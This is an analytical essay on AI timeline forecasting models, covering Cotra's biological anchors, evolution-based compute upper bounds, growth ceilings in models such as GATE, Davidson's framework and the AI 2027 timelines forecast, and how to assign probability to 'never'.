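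Erdil started from an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10^-23 joules at 3 degrees above absolute zero, so the budget is enough for about 10^47 erasures a year. He then subtracted two or three orders of magnitude because a FLOP takes many erasures, four or five because real systems are far less efficient than the minimum, two or three because most of the energy did not contribute to evolution, and two because the Earth's surface is about a hundred times hotter than 3 degrees. That left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

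Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum energy per computation, given by Landauer's principle, with the efficiency of a human. One version divides the energy in a person's food by the computation their brain performs, and the other uses only the brain's own energy. Since most sunlight never powers information processing, a joule used by a human should yield more computation than an average joule reaching the Earth, so the result should still be an upper bound. Their upper bounds were 1.67 × 10^40 FLOP using food energy and 6.07 × 10^40 using brain energy, compared with 6.19 × 10^46 using Landauer's principle. They suggested replacing Cotra's 10^41 with 1.79 × 10^40, a slightly different figure for the food version.

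The method as they describe it gives a much higher number. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 joules a second. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^13 FLOP per joule, and 4 × 10^33 joules over a billion years would yield 4 × 10^46 FLOP, six orders of magnitude above their bound. Their spreadsheet presumably makes further reductions, perhaps for energy that living things never used, but the written report doesn't explain them. Until someone accounts for the gap, 10^40 is not a safe replacement for 10^41.

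Even a correct version of the estimate would omit the compute needed to simulate the world. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

### From a bound on computation to a bound on dates

Karnofsky argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Cotra's model may be more useful for ruling out extreme views than for finding the most likely year. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. The model assumes that AI will come from one enormous training run and that computation is the only serious obstacle, and he thought both assumptions were probably false. Suitable training data might be very hard to get, which would delay the milestone, or a new kind of algorithm might bring it much earlier.

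He argued that the model still shows when a lack of computation will no longer plausibly explain the absence of transformative AI. Under Cotra's projections, developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing for a model ten times the size of a brain by 2060, and as much computation as all animals in history have performed by 2100. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and significantly surprised if it had not arrived by 2100.

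| Arrival by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

The last row matters most for setting a bound. Karnofsky accepted that developers could probably match evolution's computation by 2100, but still left a one-third chance that transformative AI would not exist by then. A modeller who treats 10^41 FLOP as a guarantee would have to reduce that chance to almost zero.

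### When the algorithms change

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Cotra's model, argued that compute requirements estimated for 2020 algorithms are nearly meaningless, because progress depends on new kinds of algorithm. No amount of computation would have turned ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3. An estimate of how much computation ELIZA needed to write good essays would not have helped predict when a computer would write them.

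Carl Shulman and others replied that computation drives most of the progress in software. On this view, researchers find good algorithms for a given amount of computation fairly soon after they can afford it, so hardware progress roughly determines when new paradigms arrive. Lin was less optimistic and could imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much longer than thirty years.

The objection weakens an upper bound less than it weakens a central estimate. If 10^41 FLOP would be enough with 2020 algorithms, a better algorithm can only lower the requirement, since the old method is still available. The bound would be looser but still true. The objection is more serious if 2020 algorithms would stop improving with more computation before they reached the milestone. No amount of computation would then be enough with 2020 algorithms, even if a later algorithm could reach the milestone with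 little computation. Evolution shows that some process can produce intelligence with a finite amount of computation, but it doesn't show that the algorithms of a particular year can.

### Bounds in later models

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a bound that doesn't depend on biology. It uses a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs that predicts a language model's error, L, from its number of parameters, N, and its amount of training data, D:

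L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

E is the error that remains at any size, and the other letters are constants. As the error falls towards E, a judge has to read more of the model's output to tell it apart from a human expert's. If the judge still can't tell the two apart after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably do the expert's work. The scaling law then gives the computation needed to reach that point.

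In the *Direct Approach* model, Epoch AI gave an 80% confidence interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the length of text a model must imitate. It also assumed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. The result is a "soft" upper bound on the compute required, because developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people word by word.

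Epoch AI wanted a forecast and not only a bound, so it moved the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP. If x is the base-10 logarithm of the original requirement, the new one is

25 + 5/7 × (x − 25)

This turns 10^32 FLOP into 10^30 and 10^39 into 10^35, so the largest requirements fall the most. In the running example, the same adjustment would lower the mean from 32 to 30 and the standard deviation from 4 to about 2.9, which would cut the probability above the supply ceiling from 17.7% to 2.1%. The 5/7 is a judgement about how loose the bound is, and in a model like this one it would affect the chance of "no date" more than the scaling law does.

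The published specification doesn't cut off the top of the requirement distribution. It includes a function for truncating distributions but applies it only to growth rates.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used the same requirement distribution as Cotra. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives his median as 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His framework assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough in 2020, although *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* allows for a "no amount would be enough" bucket in the distribution.

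Davidson's main result is truncated by date rather than by compute requirement. He estimated that the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them has a median of 2.9 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5. These figures exclude the roughly 11% of runs that did not reach full automation by 2100. The excluded runs are mostly those in which AGI is hard to develop, and Davidson found that the transition is slower when that is the case. Including them would therefore probably make the estimated transition slower.

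*GATE* sets the tightest limits. Its users choose one value for the requirement, between 10^33 and 10^41 FLOP, with a default of 10^36.5. The range comes from Cotra's distribution, but it stops at the median of the Evolution Anchor and so excludes the 15% or more of her probability above that point. It also excludes most of the Lifetime Anchor at the low end. The default is rather high for a central estimate, since about half of Cotra's probability lies below 10^35, by a rough count of the weights and medians in the table of hypotheses.

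The choice of requirement also affects the early years of a *GATE* simulation, because large-scale automation starts a fixed fraction of the way to the requirement. At the default fraction, automation begins to rise at about 10^30.6 FLOP if the requirement is 10^36.5, and at about 10^32.6 if it is 10^41.

Once computation passes the requirement, *GATE* always automates every task. An optional setting lets the simulated investors suspect that automation will level off earlier, but it never does. Epoch AI assumed full automation because it wanted to study the economic transition to AGI. The assumption is sensible for that purpose, but it means nobody can use *GATE* to estimate the chance that the transition never happens.

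| Model | Requirement (FLOP) | Treatment of the top end |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | medians from 10^28 to 10^41 | open tail beyond the six hypotheses |
| *Direct Approach* (Epoch AI) | from a scaling law, moved towards 10^25 | no cut on the requirement |
| Davidson | median 10^36 | takeoff results exclude runs that miss 2100 |
| *GATE* | 10^33 to 10^41, default 10^36.5 | no values above 10^41 |

### Choosing a bound and allowing for its failure

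A modeller who wants an upper bound should first write down the argument for it in one or two sentences, including which year's algorithms it assumes. For example, "Evolution produced intelligence with about 10^41 FLOP of neural computation, and researchers with 2020 algorithms could do at least as well" is specific enough for someone to disagree with, unlike "10^41 is very large".

The modeller next needs to estimate the probability that the requirement is above the bound. This is lower than the probability that the argument for the bound is wrong, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose the modeller gives a 30% chance that the evolution argument fails, because evolution was lucky, the estimate leaves out some computation, or 2020 algorithms are too limited. If it fails, they think there is a one-in-three chance that the requirement exceeds 10^41. The probability that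 the requirement is above the bound is then 10%.

In the running example, this matters far more than the bound itself. Truncating the requirement distribution at 10^41 FLOP lowers the share with no date from 17.7% to 16.6%. Giving 10% to requirements above the bound, and scaling the rest of the distribution down to 90%, raises it to 24.9%:

0.9 × 16.6% + 10% = 24.9%

Finally, the modeller has to decide where to put the 10%, which depends on why the argument might fail. If evolution was lucky, the probability should go on higher finite values, perhaps up to Erdil's 10^47. If the count left out the compute needed to simulate a world, the probability should be spread over a much wider range of higher values. If 2020 algorithms would level off before the milestone, no finite value is right, and the probability should be a point mass on "no amount is enough".

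When supply stops at 10^36 FLOP, none of these cases gets a date, so the modeller can keep the 10% as a single total. If effective computation could eventually reach 10^45 FLOP, some of the cases with higher finite requirements would get a late date, but the point mass still would not.

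## Setting limits on growth and rates of progress

A simulated run produces no date if its requirement is higher than supply ever gets. This can happen because the modeller sets a high requirement or limits supply. Limits on supply are easier to overlook because they are often among the settings for growth.

In the running example, lowering the supply ceiling from 10^36 to 10^35 FLOP raises the share of runs with no date from 17.7% to 25.3%. Raising the median of the original requirement curve from 10^32 to 10^33 FLOP instead raises it to 24.3%. The two shares would match exactly if the example had no floor at 10^27 FLOP.

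Slower growth can increase the share of runs with no date, depending on what limits the growth. If supply grows half as fast but still reaches 10^36 FLOP, the median moves from 5.5 years to 11 and the share stays at 17.7%. If growth instead ends after nine years regardless of its rate, perhaps because funding runs out, halving the rate leaves supply at 10^31.5 FLOP and the share rises to 61.5%.

Growth in supply could also slow without stopping. Suppose that after year nine supply grows by 3% a year, roughly as fast as a large economy. It then takes 78 years to grow by an order of magnitude, and the 90th percentile, which had no date before, falls about 116 years from now. This is a different forecast from "never", though for most practical purposes it is no more useful.

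### The limits in the biological anchors model

Part 4 of Cotra's report forecasts spending, hardware and algorithms. Each improves at a roughly steady exponential rate and then levels off.

| Input | Starting point in 2025 | Growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion | doubles every 2 years at first | 1% of the largest economy's yearly output |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 |
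| Algorithms | requirement with 2020 methods, less progress since | requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 2 to 5 orders of magnitude below the 2020 requirement |

Cotra based the spending limit on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. She expected transformative AI to be worth more than either, so she allowed a project 1% of the largest economy's output each year for five years, or 5% of one year's output in total. She assumed the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which limits the run to 1% of one year's output.

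The hardware limit is less well supported. It allows six orders of magnitude of improvement, which *Transformative AI and Compute* points out is half of what hardware achieved between the 1960s and the 2020s. Cotra itemised the gains for roughly the first twenty years: a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and 8 from cheaper production once designs change less often. Together these give a factor of 144, or a doubling every 2.8 years. The other four orders of magnitude depend largely on technologies that may not work out, such as optical computing and three-dimensional circuits. She considered her hardware numbers the least robust in the report, particularly after 2040.

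She set a separate limit on algorithmic progress for each hypothesis about the requirement. The limit is two orders of magnitude for the Lifetime Anchor and Short Horizon hypotheses, three for the Genome Anchor and Medium Horizon, four for Long Horizon and five for the Evolution Anchor. She reasoned that if the requirement is already low, researchers have less waste left to remove.

These limits together determine how much of the requirement distribution remains unaffordable. One per cent of US output was about $200 billion in 2020, and at 3% growth it would be about $2 trillion in 2100. At 10^24 FLOP per dollar, that buys 2 × 10^36 FLOP. Better algorithms meanwhile lower the median of the Evolution Anchor from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36. The affordable compute is then only slightly above the median, so nearly half of that hypothesis's probability is on requirements that are still unaffordable in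 2100.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that in Cotra's model, the probability under the Evolution Anchor reaches 50% around 2090 and then stays near that level. The essay attributes the flattening mainly to the limits on algorithms and hardware, which take effect after about 45 and 50 years respectively. After that, the supply of compute grows only as fast as the economy.

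Without those two limits, supply in 2100 would be about ten orders of magnitude above the Evolution Anchor's median instead of roughly equal to it, and would exceed nearly all of the distribution. The late part of Cotra's forecast therefore depends heavily on two numbers that she had not researched deeply.

### What superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). Some questions were about the price of computation, spending on AI experiments and the efficiency of algorithms. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model.

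| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for spending to double, long run | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Chance that enough computation is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance that enough computation is affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

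With the superforecasters' most conservative inputs, the chance by 2100 was only 31%, so the forecast had no median date this century.

The tournament had no questions about Cotra's limits, and Hadshar did not change them. The forecast for 2100 fell because growth was too slow to reach them by then. In a model that ends in 2100, slow growth acts as a limit even if nobody sets one. If $35 million doubles every 8.4 years, it becomes about $17 billion in 2100, less than 1% of what Cotra's spending limit would allow.

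For algorithms, the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra, but this made little difference. At their rate, algorithms would improve by three orders of magnitude in 16 years and then hit the limit for the Medium Horizon hypothesis. Hadshar also tried a halving time of 2.7 years, since progress on general abilities may be slower than on the image-recognition benchmark in the forecasting question. This did not shift the results significantly, probably because algorithms would still reach the limit after 27 years, long before 2100.

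The main disagreement was about spending. Many of the superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra based her estimate on what large companies could afford. Some teams argued that experiments lasting more than a few months are unwise, which would limit the cost of any single one. Others thought AI might affect the economy so much that the spending ceiling could rise arbitrarily high. If they are right, a cap of 1% of output would do little to limit spending, because output would grow faster as AI improved.

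Early evidence favoured Cotra on hardware prices. By 2023, FLOP per dollar had passed both the superforecasters' figure for 2024 and the higher figure Cotra had adopted in 2022. The largest training run had also cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, but still far less than the $1 billion Cotra forecast for 2025.

Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs gives a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that transformative AI, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, would arrive by then. The superforecasters' doubts must have come mostly from something other than the growth rates in the table.

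### Barnett's objection to the hardware forecast

Matthew Barnett, who later helped develop the scaling-law bound, thought Cotra's forecast of hardware progress was too fast. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), he expected the price of computation to halve every three or four years at best. It had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and he doubted that engineers would suddenly find a way to speed up progress after such a slowdown. He gave about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

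At his rate, hardware would reach the same limit that Cotra sets, but later. FLOP per dollar has to double about 21 times to get from 4 × 10^17 to 10^24. With steady doublings, that takes until 2078 at Cotra's rate and until 2099 at one doubling every 3.5 years. The forecast for 2100 would change much less than the forecast for 2050, when FLOP per dollar would be a seventh of what it would be at Cotra's rate.

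A commenter on Barnett's post proposed a limit that Cotra's model leaves out. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles roughly every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that started operating in 2020 cost $17 billion, and world output that year was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost a year of world output by around 2080. Another commenter replied that factories have also become more productive, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. The arithmetic still implies that hardware can't keep improving in quite the same way for the rest of the century, but it doesn't determine the final FLOP per dollar.

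Barnett also objected that Cotra used a single number for each of these inputs. The spread in her forecast came from the requirement distribution, so the dates did not reflect her uncertainty about growth. Giving the growth rates a range would thicken both tails of the forecast, as a reader pointed out to him, and the early tail turned out to be the one that mattered.

### The rate that turned out to be wrong

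The 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective compares Cotra's growth rates with the actual ones, using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's version of the model. Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, or about one order of magnitude, which is also the rate in the running example.

Cotra's forecasts were fairly close on spending and hardware prices. Most of the error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she forecast. She had started from a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered the rate because she expected researchers to make faster progress on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on general ability. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on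 hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

Growth by a factor of 3.6 a year adds up to 5.6 orders of magnitude over ten years, and growth by a factor of 10.7 a year adds up to 10.3. With the corrected rates, Davidson's model gives an AGI date of 2030 instead of 2043.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that a rate was wrong, which is enough to explain the error in the median. But the same evidence suggests that the limits on algorithmic progress were also too low. If algorithms have improved threefold every year since 2020, their total improvement passed Cotra's limit for the Short Horizon hypothesis (two orders of magnitude) in 2024 and her limit for Medium Horizon (three) in 2026. With the corrected rate and the original limits, the model would show algorithmic progress stopping by now under both hypotheses.

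The limits could still be right, since gains measured on today's language models may not carry over fully to whatever a transformative model needs. A quick way to check any ceiling is to divide the remaining distance to it by the current rate of progress. If the answer is a year or two, the modeller is predicting that progress will soon stop and needs a reason for it.

### A bound on the date in the AI 2027 model

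Cotra set her limits explicitly, but in *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, one limit came from the shape of a curve and removed late dates from the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extrapolates the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

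The April 2025 version starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland's median for the horizon a superhuman coder would need is 10 years of working time, at 2,000 hours per year, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. He thought a horizon of about six months would be enough on real work, but raised the figure to account for METR's test tasks and how METR times the people who do them.

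If H is the required horizon in hours, the number of doublings needed is

n = log2(H / 0.25)

With constant doublings, the wait is 4.5 × n months. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, it is

4.5 × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) months

Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling takes the same time as the last, a 45% chance that each takes 10% less (r = 0.9), and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more (r = 1.1). The table shows the wait in months.

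| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 | 28 | 65 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 | 365 |
| Any length at all | no limit | no limit | 45 | no limit |

This calculation leaves out the model's other adjustments, including those for cost and speed, unreleased AI models, and AI speeding up AI research.

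The low and high ends of Lifland's interval are 62 months apart if the doubling time is constant, but only 13 months apart if each doubling is shorter than the last. In the second case, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the wait can never exceed 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. Counted from March 2025, that limit falls in December 2028, and even a requirement of a million years would be met by then.

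In nearly half of the runs, the long upper tail that Lifland gave the requirement has almost no effect, because the arrival date has an upper bound of ten times the first doubling time. The 80% interval for that doubling time is 2.5 to 9 months, so the 80% interval for the bound is 25 to 90 months.

### The dispute over the curve

The curve reaches infinity at a date that depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% setting, so neither the starting horizon nor the requirement can delay arrival beyond that date. A computational physicist who examined the code objected to this property. When another reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

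The physicist also objected that the model gave no range for the 10%, although it was one of the model's most influential numbers, and that the evidence for it was thin. Lifland and Jurkovic had given two main reasons for expecting doublings to get shorter. The first was that METR's data showed a doubling time of 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, compared with 7 months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. The second was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

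The first reason rests on few data points, as they acknowledged, and a one-off gain from training AI to work as agents could also explain them. The second is plausible, but the curve implies specifically that the step from one month to two months takes about 63% as long as the step from one day to two days. Nobody has measured this. For AI, the step from one month to two might even take more time, since far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones.

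Lifland replies to the nanosecond test that the settings should be chosen together. Anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also lower the probability that doublings are already getting shorter, because the arguments that they are getting shorter are stronger at long horizons. This is a fair reply about the starting point, but it doesn't address the problem that a requirement of any size is still met within 45 months.

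He also revised the model in May 2025, crediting Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes. The probability that doublings get shorter now starts lower and rises as the horizon grows, which delayed this method's median by five months. Replacing the fixed 10% with a range added one month. Changing how the model converts research effort into progress had the largest effect, a delay of 13 months. Overall, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the upper end of the 80% interval moved from 2039 to 2052.

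The revision loosens the bound but doesn't remove it. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months. If each takes 2% less, it becomes infinite after 225 months. The same kind of bound applies to runs where doublings start to shorten later, counted from when the shortening starts.

There is a reasonable case for a curve that reaches infinity. An AI that could handle tasks of any length as reliably as people do would have no finite time horizon, so a trend that leads to such an AI must pass every finite horizon at some point. This reasoning doesn't give a date, but a fixed percentage does. A modeller who uses such a curve should work out the date it implies and decide whether they believe it, separately from whether they think the curve must reach infinity.

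### Growth that slows because its inputs slow

Progress can also slow down in a model, such as Davidson's, because the money, chips and researchers behind that progress grow more slowly. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he replaces Cotra's steady exponential growth in hardware and algorithms with semi-endogenous growth, an economic model in which each improvement takes more research than the last.

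Lifland's May revision adopted the rule from Davidson's model that each doubling of the total research ever done brings the same amount of progress. Progress is steady while research effort grows exponentially, because the total then doubles at regular intervals. If effort stops growing, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. For example, a field that has accumulated ten years' worth of work at its current size needs another ten years to double the total, then 20, then 40. Progress never stops, but it can take centuries to meet a requirement that is many doublings away.

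The original April version had a simpler slowdown in its second method, which adds up the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real job. It halved the growth of computing power from 2029, because companies would struggle to keep raising their investment. It also slowed the human contribution to research if no superhuman coder had arrived by about 2028. To combine this with help from AI, Lifland and Jurkovic took the geometric mean of two cases, one in which AI multiplies human effort and one in which it adds to it. If R is the normal pace of progress, the slower pace is

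√(0.5R × (R − 0.5))

With no help from AI, R is 1 and the pace falls by half. If AI has raised R to 5, the pace falls by about a third, to about 3.4. The slowdown is therefore most severe in the runs where AI has helped least, which are already the late ones.

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, the time horizon depends on effective computation instead of the date, so slower growth in inputs changes what a curve like the one in *AI 2027* implies. Suppose, for illustration, that effective computation grows by one order of magnitude a year. The first doubling of the horizon then takes 0.375 orders of magnitude, and if each later doubling takes 10% less than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.75 orders of magnitude, or 3.75 years.

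At a constant rate of growth, this takes the same 45 months. If growth slows to a quarter of an order of magnitude a year after the first two years, it takes nine years. If supply stops growing after three orders of magnitude, the horizon levels off at about five years of work and never reaches Lifland's median requirement of ten years. Linking the horizon to inputs makes late dates and "never" possible again, even when each doubling is shorter than the last.

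### The maximum score on a benchmark

Some models extrapolate test scores, and most tests have a maximum. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens out below a ceiling U:

score at time t = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here k sets how steep the curve is and m is the date at which the score reaches half of U.

The second method in *Timelines Forecast* begins with such a curve for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly the average score they expected from the best person. Nobody knows the maximum score, so they drew U from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 during 2026, and changing U by 0.25 moved the date by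 around half a year.

The ceiling matters this little only because it is almost always well above the target. A normal distribution with these settings puts 2.3% of its probability below the target of 1.5, and in those cases the curve never reaches it. The benchmark's creators had estimated a ceiling for each task, and the midpoints of those estimates averaged 1.67. If the forecast of "saturated in 2026" had used 1.67 as the mean, with the same standard deviation, this modest change would have raised the chance of never reaching the target to about 25%.

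That "never" would refer only to the test. If no solution can score above 1.4, an AI that scores 1.4 has the best possible score, and a target of 1.5 was a mistake. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 1.5 partly to make sure it was achievable. They also did not base the saturation date on the curve alone. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, much wider than uncertainty about the ceiling would produce.

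### Physical limits on accelerating progress

If AI improves the software that runs it, each improvement may speed up the next, so that the calculation gives infinite progress by a finite date. A modeller can prevent this by setting a physical limit on how efficient software can become. The limit barely changes the early dates in a forecast but greatly affects the total amount of change.

Suppose that the first order of magnitude of software progress takes 12 months and each further one takes 20% less time. Without a limit, progress becomes infinite after 60 months. With a limit of six orders of magnitude, it stops after 44 months, and with a limit of twelve, after 56. Raising the limit from six to twelve makes the final software a million times more efficient, but doesn't change the date of any milestone that needs fewer than six orders of magnitude.

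The limit matters most for questions about extreme outcomes, such as whether ten years of progress could happen in one. At the recent pace of a threefold improvement a year, ten years of algorithmic progress is 4.8 orders of magnitude. If software is only four orders of magnitude from its limit, that much progress is impossible however fast AI works, but if the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, whether it could happen in a year depends on AI's speed.

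### Giving the ceiling a range

Most of these ceilings are rough guesses, so using a single value makes a forecast look more certain than it is. If the modeller in the running example gives equal chances to ceilings of 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP instead of using 10^36, the share with no date is 34.5% under the lower ceiling and 7.5% under the higher one. The average is 21.0%, up from the original 17.7%, because lowering the ceiling by a factor of 100 cuts off more probability than raising it by the same factor restores. The median stays at 5.5 years because supply passes the median requirement before it reaches either ceiling.

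## Deciding what "never" covers and how much probability it gets

The 17.7% in the running example is the chance that supply stops growing before it reaches the requirement. Someone who says that advanced AI will never arrive may mean that supply will fall short in this way, or they may mean that machines can't think, that language models are the wrong approach, or that a war will come first. These claims belong in different parts of a model and need different probabilities.

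### Five meanings of "never"

| Meaning | Where it enters a model | What could still produce a date |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | a point mass that no method and no amount of computation can reach | nothing |
| Not achievable with a stated generation of methods | a point mass or open tail in the requirement distribution | a new method |
| Achievable, but beyond the supply ceiling | the comparison of requirement with supply | a higher ceiling or a cheaper method |
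| Not before a stated year | the year in which the simulation ends | more time |
| Prevented by war, catastrophe or policy | a yearly chance of stopping, or an assumption that nothing stops it | recovery, or a change of policy |

The first four rows overlap. A milestone that is impossible in principle is also out of reach of today's methods, above every supply ceiling and absent in 2100, so adding the rows' probabilities counts the same outcomes several times. Giving 10% to requirements above 10^41 FLOP raised the share of runs with no date to 24.9%, which already includes the 10%. A forecaster who adds another 10% for "today's methods fail" and 2% for "impossible" gets 36.9%, which is far too high.

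Prevention is different because a war can stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded. If 24.9% of the runs have no date for technical reasons, and there is an independent 10% chance that something stops the others first, the total is

1 − 0.751 × 0.9 = 32.4%

Putting every cause of "never" into a single category makes the model hard to revise correctly. Suppose the modeller decides that a new algorithm might produce a date in some of the runs that had none. If the category also includes runs in which a nuclear war stopped AI development, the revision will wrongly give dates to some of those runs too.

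### Cotra's 10%

Cotra gave about a 10% chance that none of her six hypotheses would work in any form, even if researchers had all the data and training environments they needed. She thought 25% would be defensible but didn't see how anyone could defend 50% or more, though she allowed that she might be missing some arguments.

Besides the likely savings over evolution and the efficiency of machine learning so far, Cotra pointed to the size of the run. The Evolution Anchor requires almost twenty orders of magnitude more computation than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. That would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the models of the time, on much more data than current trends would suggest. She doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail, since most of them never consider it. This is a good argument against a very high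 probability of failure, but ignorance about such a run gives little reason to prefer 10% to 25%.

This choice affects the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports Cotra's headline results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 2100 figure is more exactly 78%, and all of it comes from the six hypotheses, which together have 90% of the weight. Varying that total while keeping their relative weights the same changes the results as follows.

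| Probability beyond all six hypotheses | Arrival by 2052 | Arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 87% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 50% | 78% |
| 25% | 42% | 65% |
| 50% | 28% | 43% |

If 50% of the probability is set aside for compute requirements that the hypotheses don't cover, the forecast has no median date this century. Cotra sets aside 10%, which accounts for 10 of the 22 percentage points that have no date before 2100. The other 12 come from requirements that her hypotheses cover but that nobody can afford by then.

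The calculation depends on the assumption that transformative AI won't arrive this century if the requirement with 2020 methods is larger than the Evolution Anchor predicts. The "dummy distribution" that Cotra drew for the 10% has no effect on any of these numbers, and she called its location completely irrelevant.

Cotra called this assumption "somewhat conservative", but it seems more conservative than that. Her requirement distribution is conditional on the architectures and algorithms of 2020, so the 10% applies to those methods, not to the methods of 2050 or 2090. Her model also assumes that better algorithms can lower the requirement by up to five orders of magnitude under the Evolution Anchor, but that eighty years of research would not lower a requirement in the 10% at all, even one slightly above that anchor.

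Her own explanation of how the lower-compute hypotheses might fail suggests a better treatment. Existing training techniques might get stuck on poor solutions however large the run, and a new technique could remove that obstacle. Alternatively, the techniques might work but need a model many orders of magnitude larger than the brain, or far more training experience than expected. New algorithms would help less reliably in that case.

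### Replacing the lump with a second route

A modeller can keep the 10% and still give some of it dates. Let m be the probability that current methods fail, and let h be the chance in any year that a new paradigm arrives and is good enough to reach the milestone. After t years, the probability that still has no date is

m × (1 − h)^t

If a share z of the lump is impossible in principle, no new paradigm can help that share, and the formula becomes

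m × (z + (1 − z) × (1 − h)^t)

The rate h multiplies two guesses. If a major new paradigm has a 6% chance of appearing each year, and one in three such paradigms would be good enough, h is 2%. If we apply that rate to Cotra's lump from 2020 onwards, about 80% of the lump moves to dates before 2100, which raises her probability of arrival by 2100 from 78% to 86%.

The table applies the same idea to the 17.7% in the running example, assuming that a successful new paradigm would need no more computation than developers already have. The last column uses a rate that declines over time, which the next few paragraphs explain.

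| | No second route | 2% a year | 2% a year, 3 points impossible | Declining rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date after 10 years | 17.7% | 14.5% | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| No date after 25 years | 17.7% | 10.7% | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| No date after 75 years | 17.7% | 3.9% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| 90th percentile | no date | 28 years | 37 years | 12 years |

At 2% a year, the median falls only from 5.5 years to 5.4. It falls to about five years if a new paradigm can also overtake current methods in runs where those would have succeeded anyway. The main change is that the 90th percentile now has a date, but that date depends heavily on an unknown rate.

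One source for the rate is Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for something equals the time since it last happened. The architecture behind language models appeared nine years before the essay, so the median wait for another advance that large is nine years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which appeared sixteen years before the essay, it is sixteen years. The essay also gives a 25% chance that the smaller advance arrives within three years, and the same chance that the larger one arrives within five.

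These figures fit a simple formula. If a is the number of years since the last such advance, the chance of still waiting after t more years is

a / (a + t)

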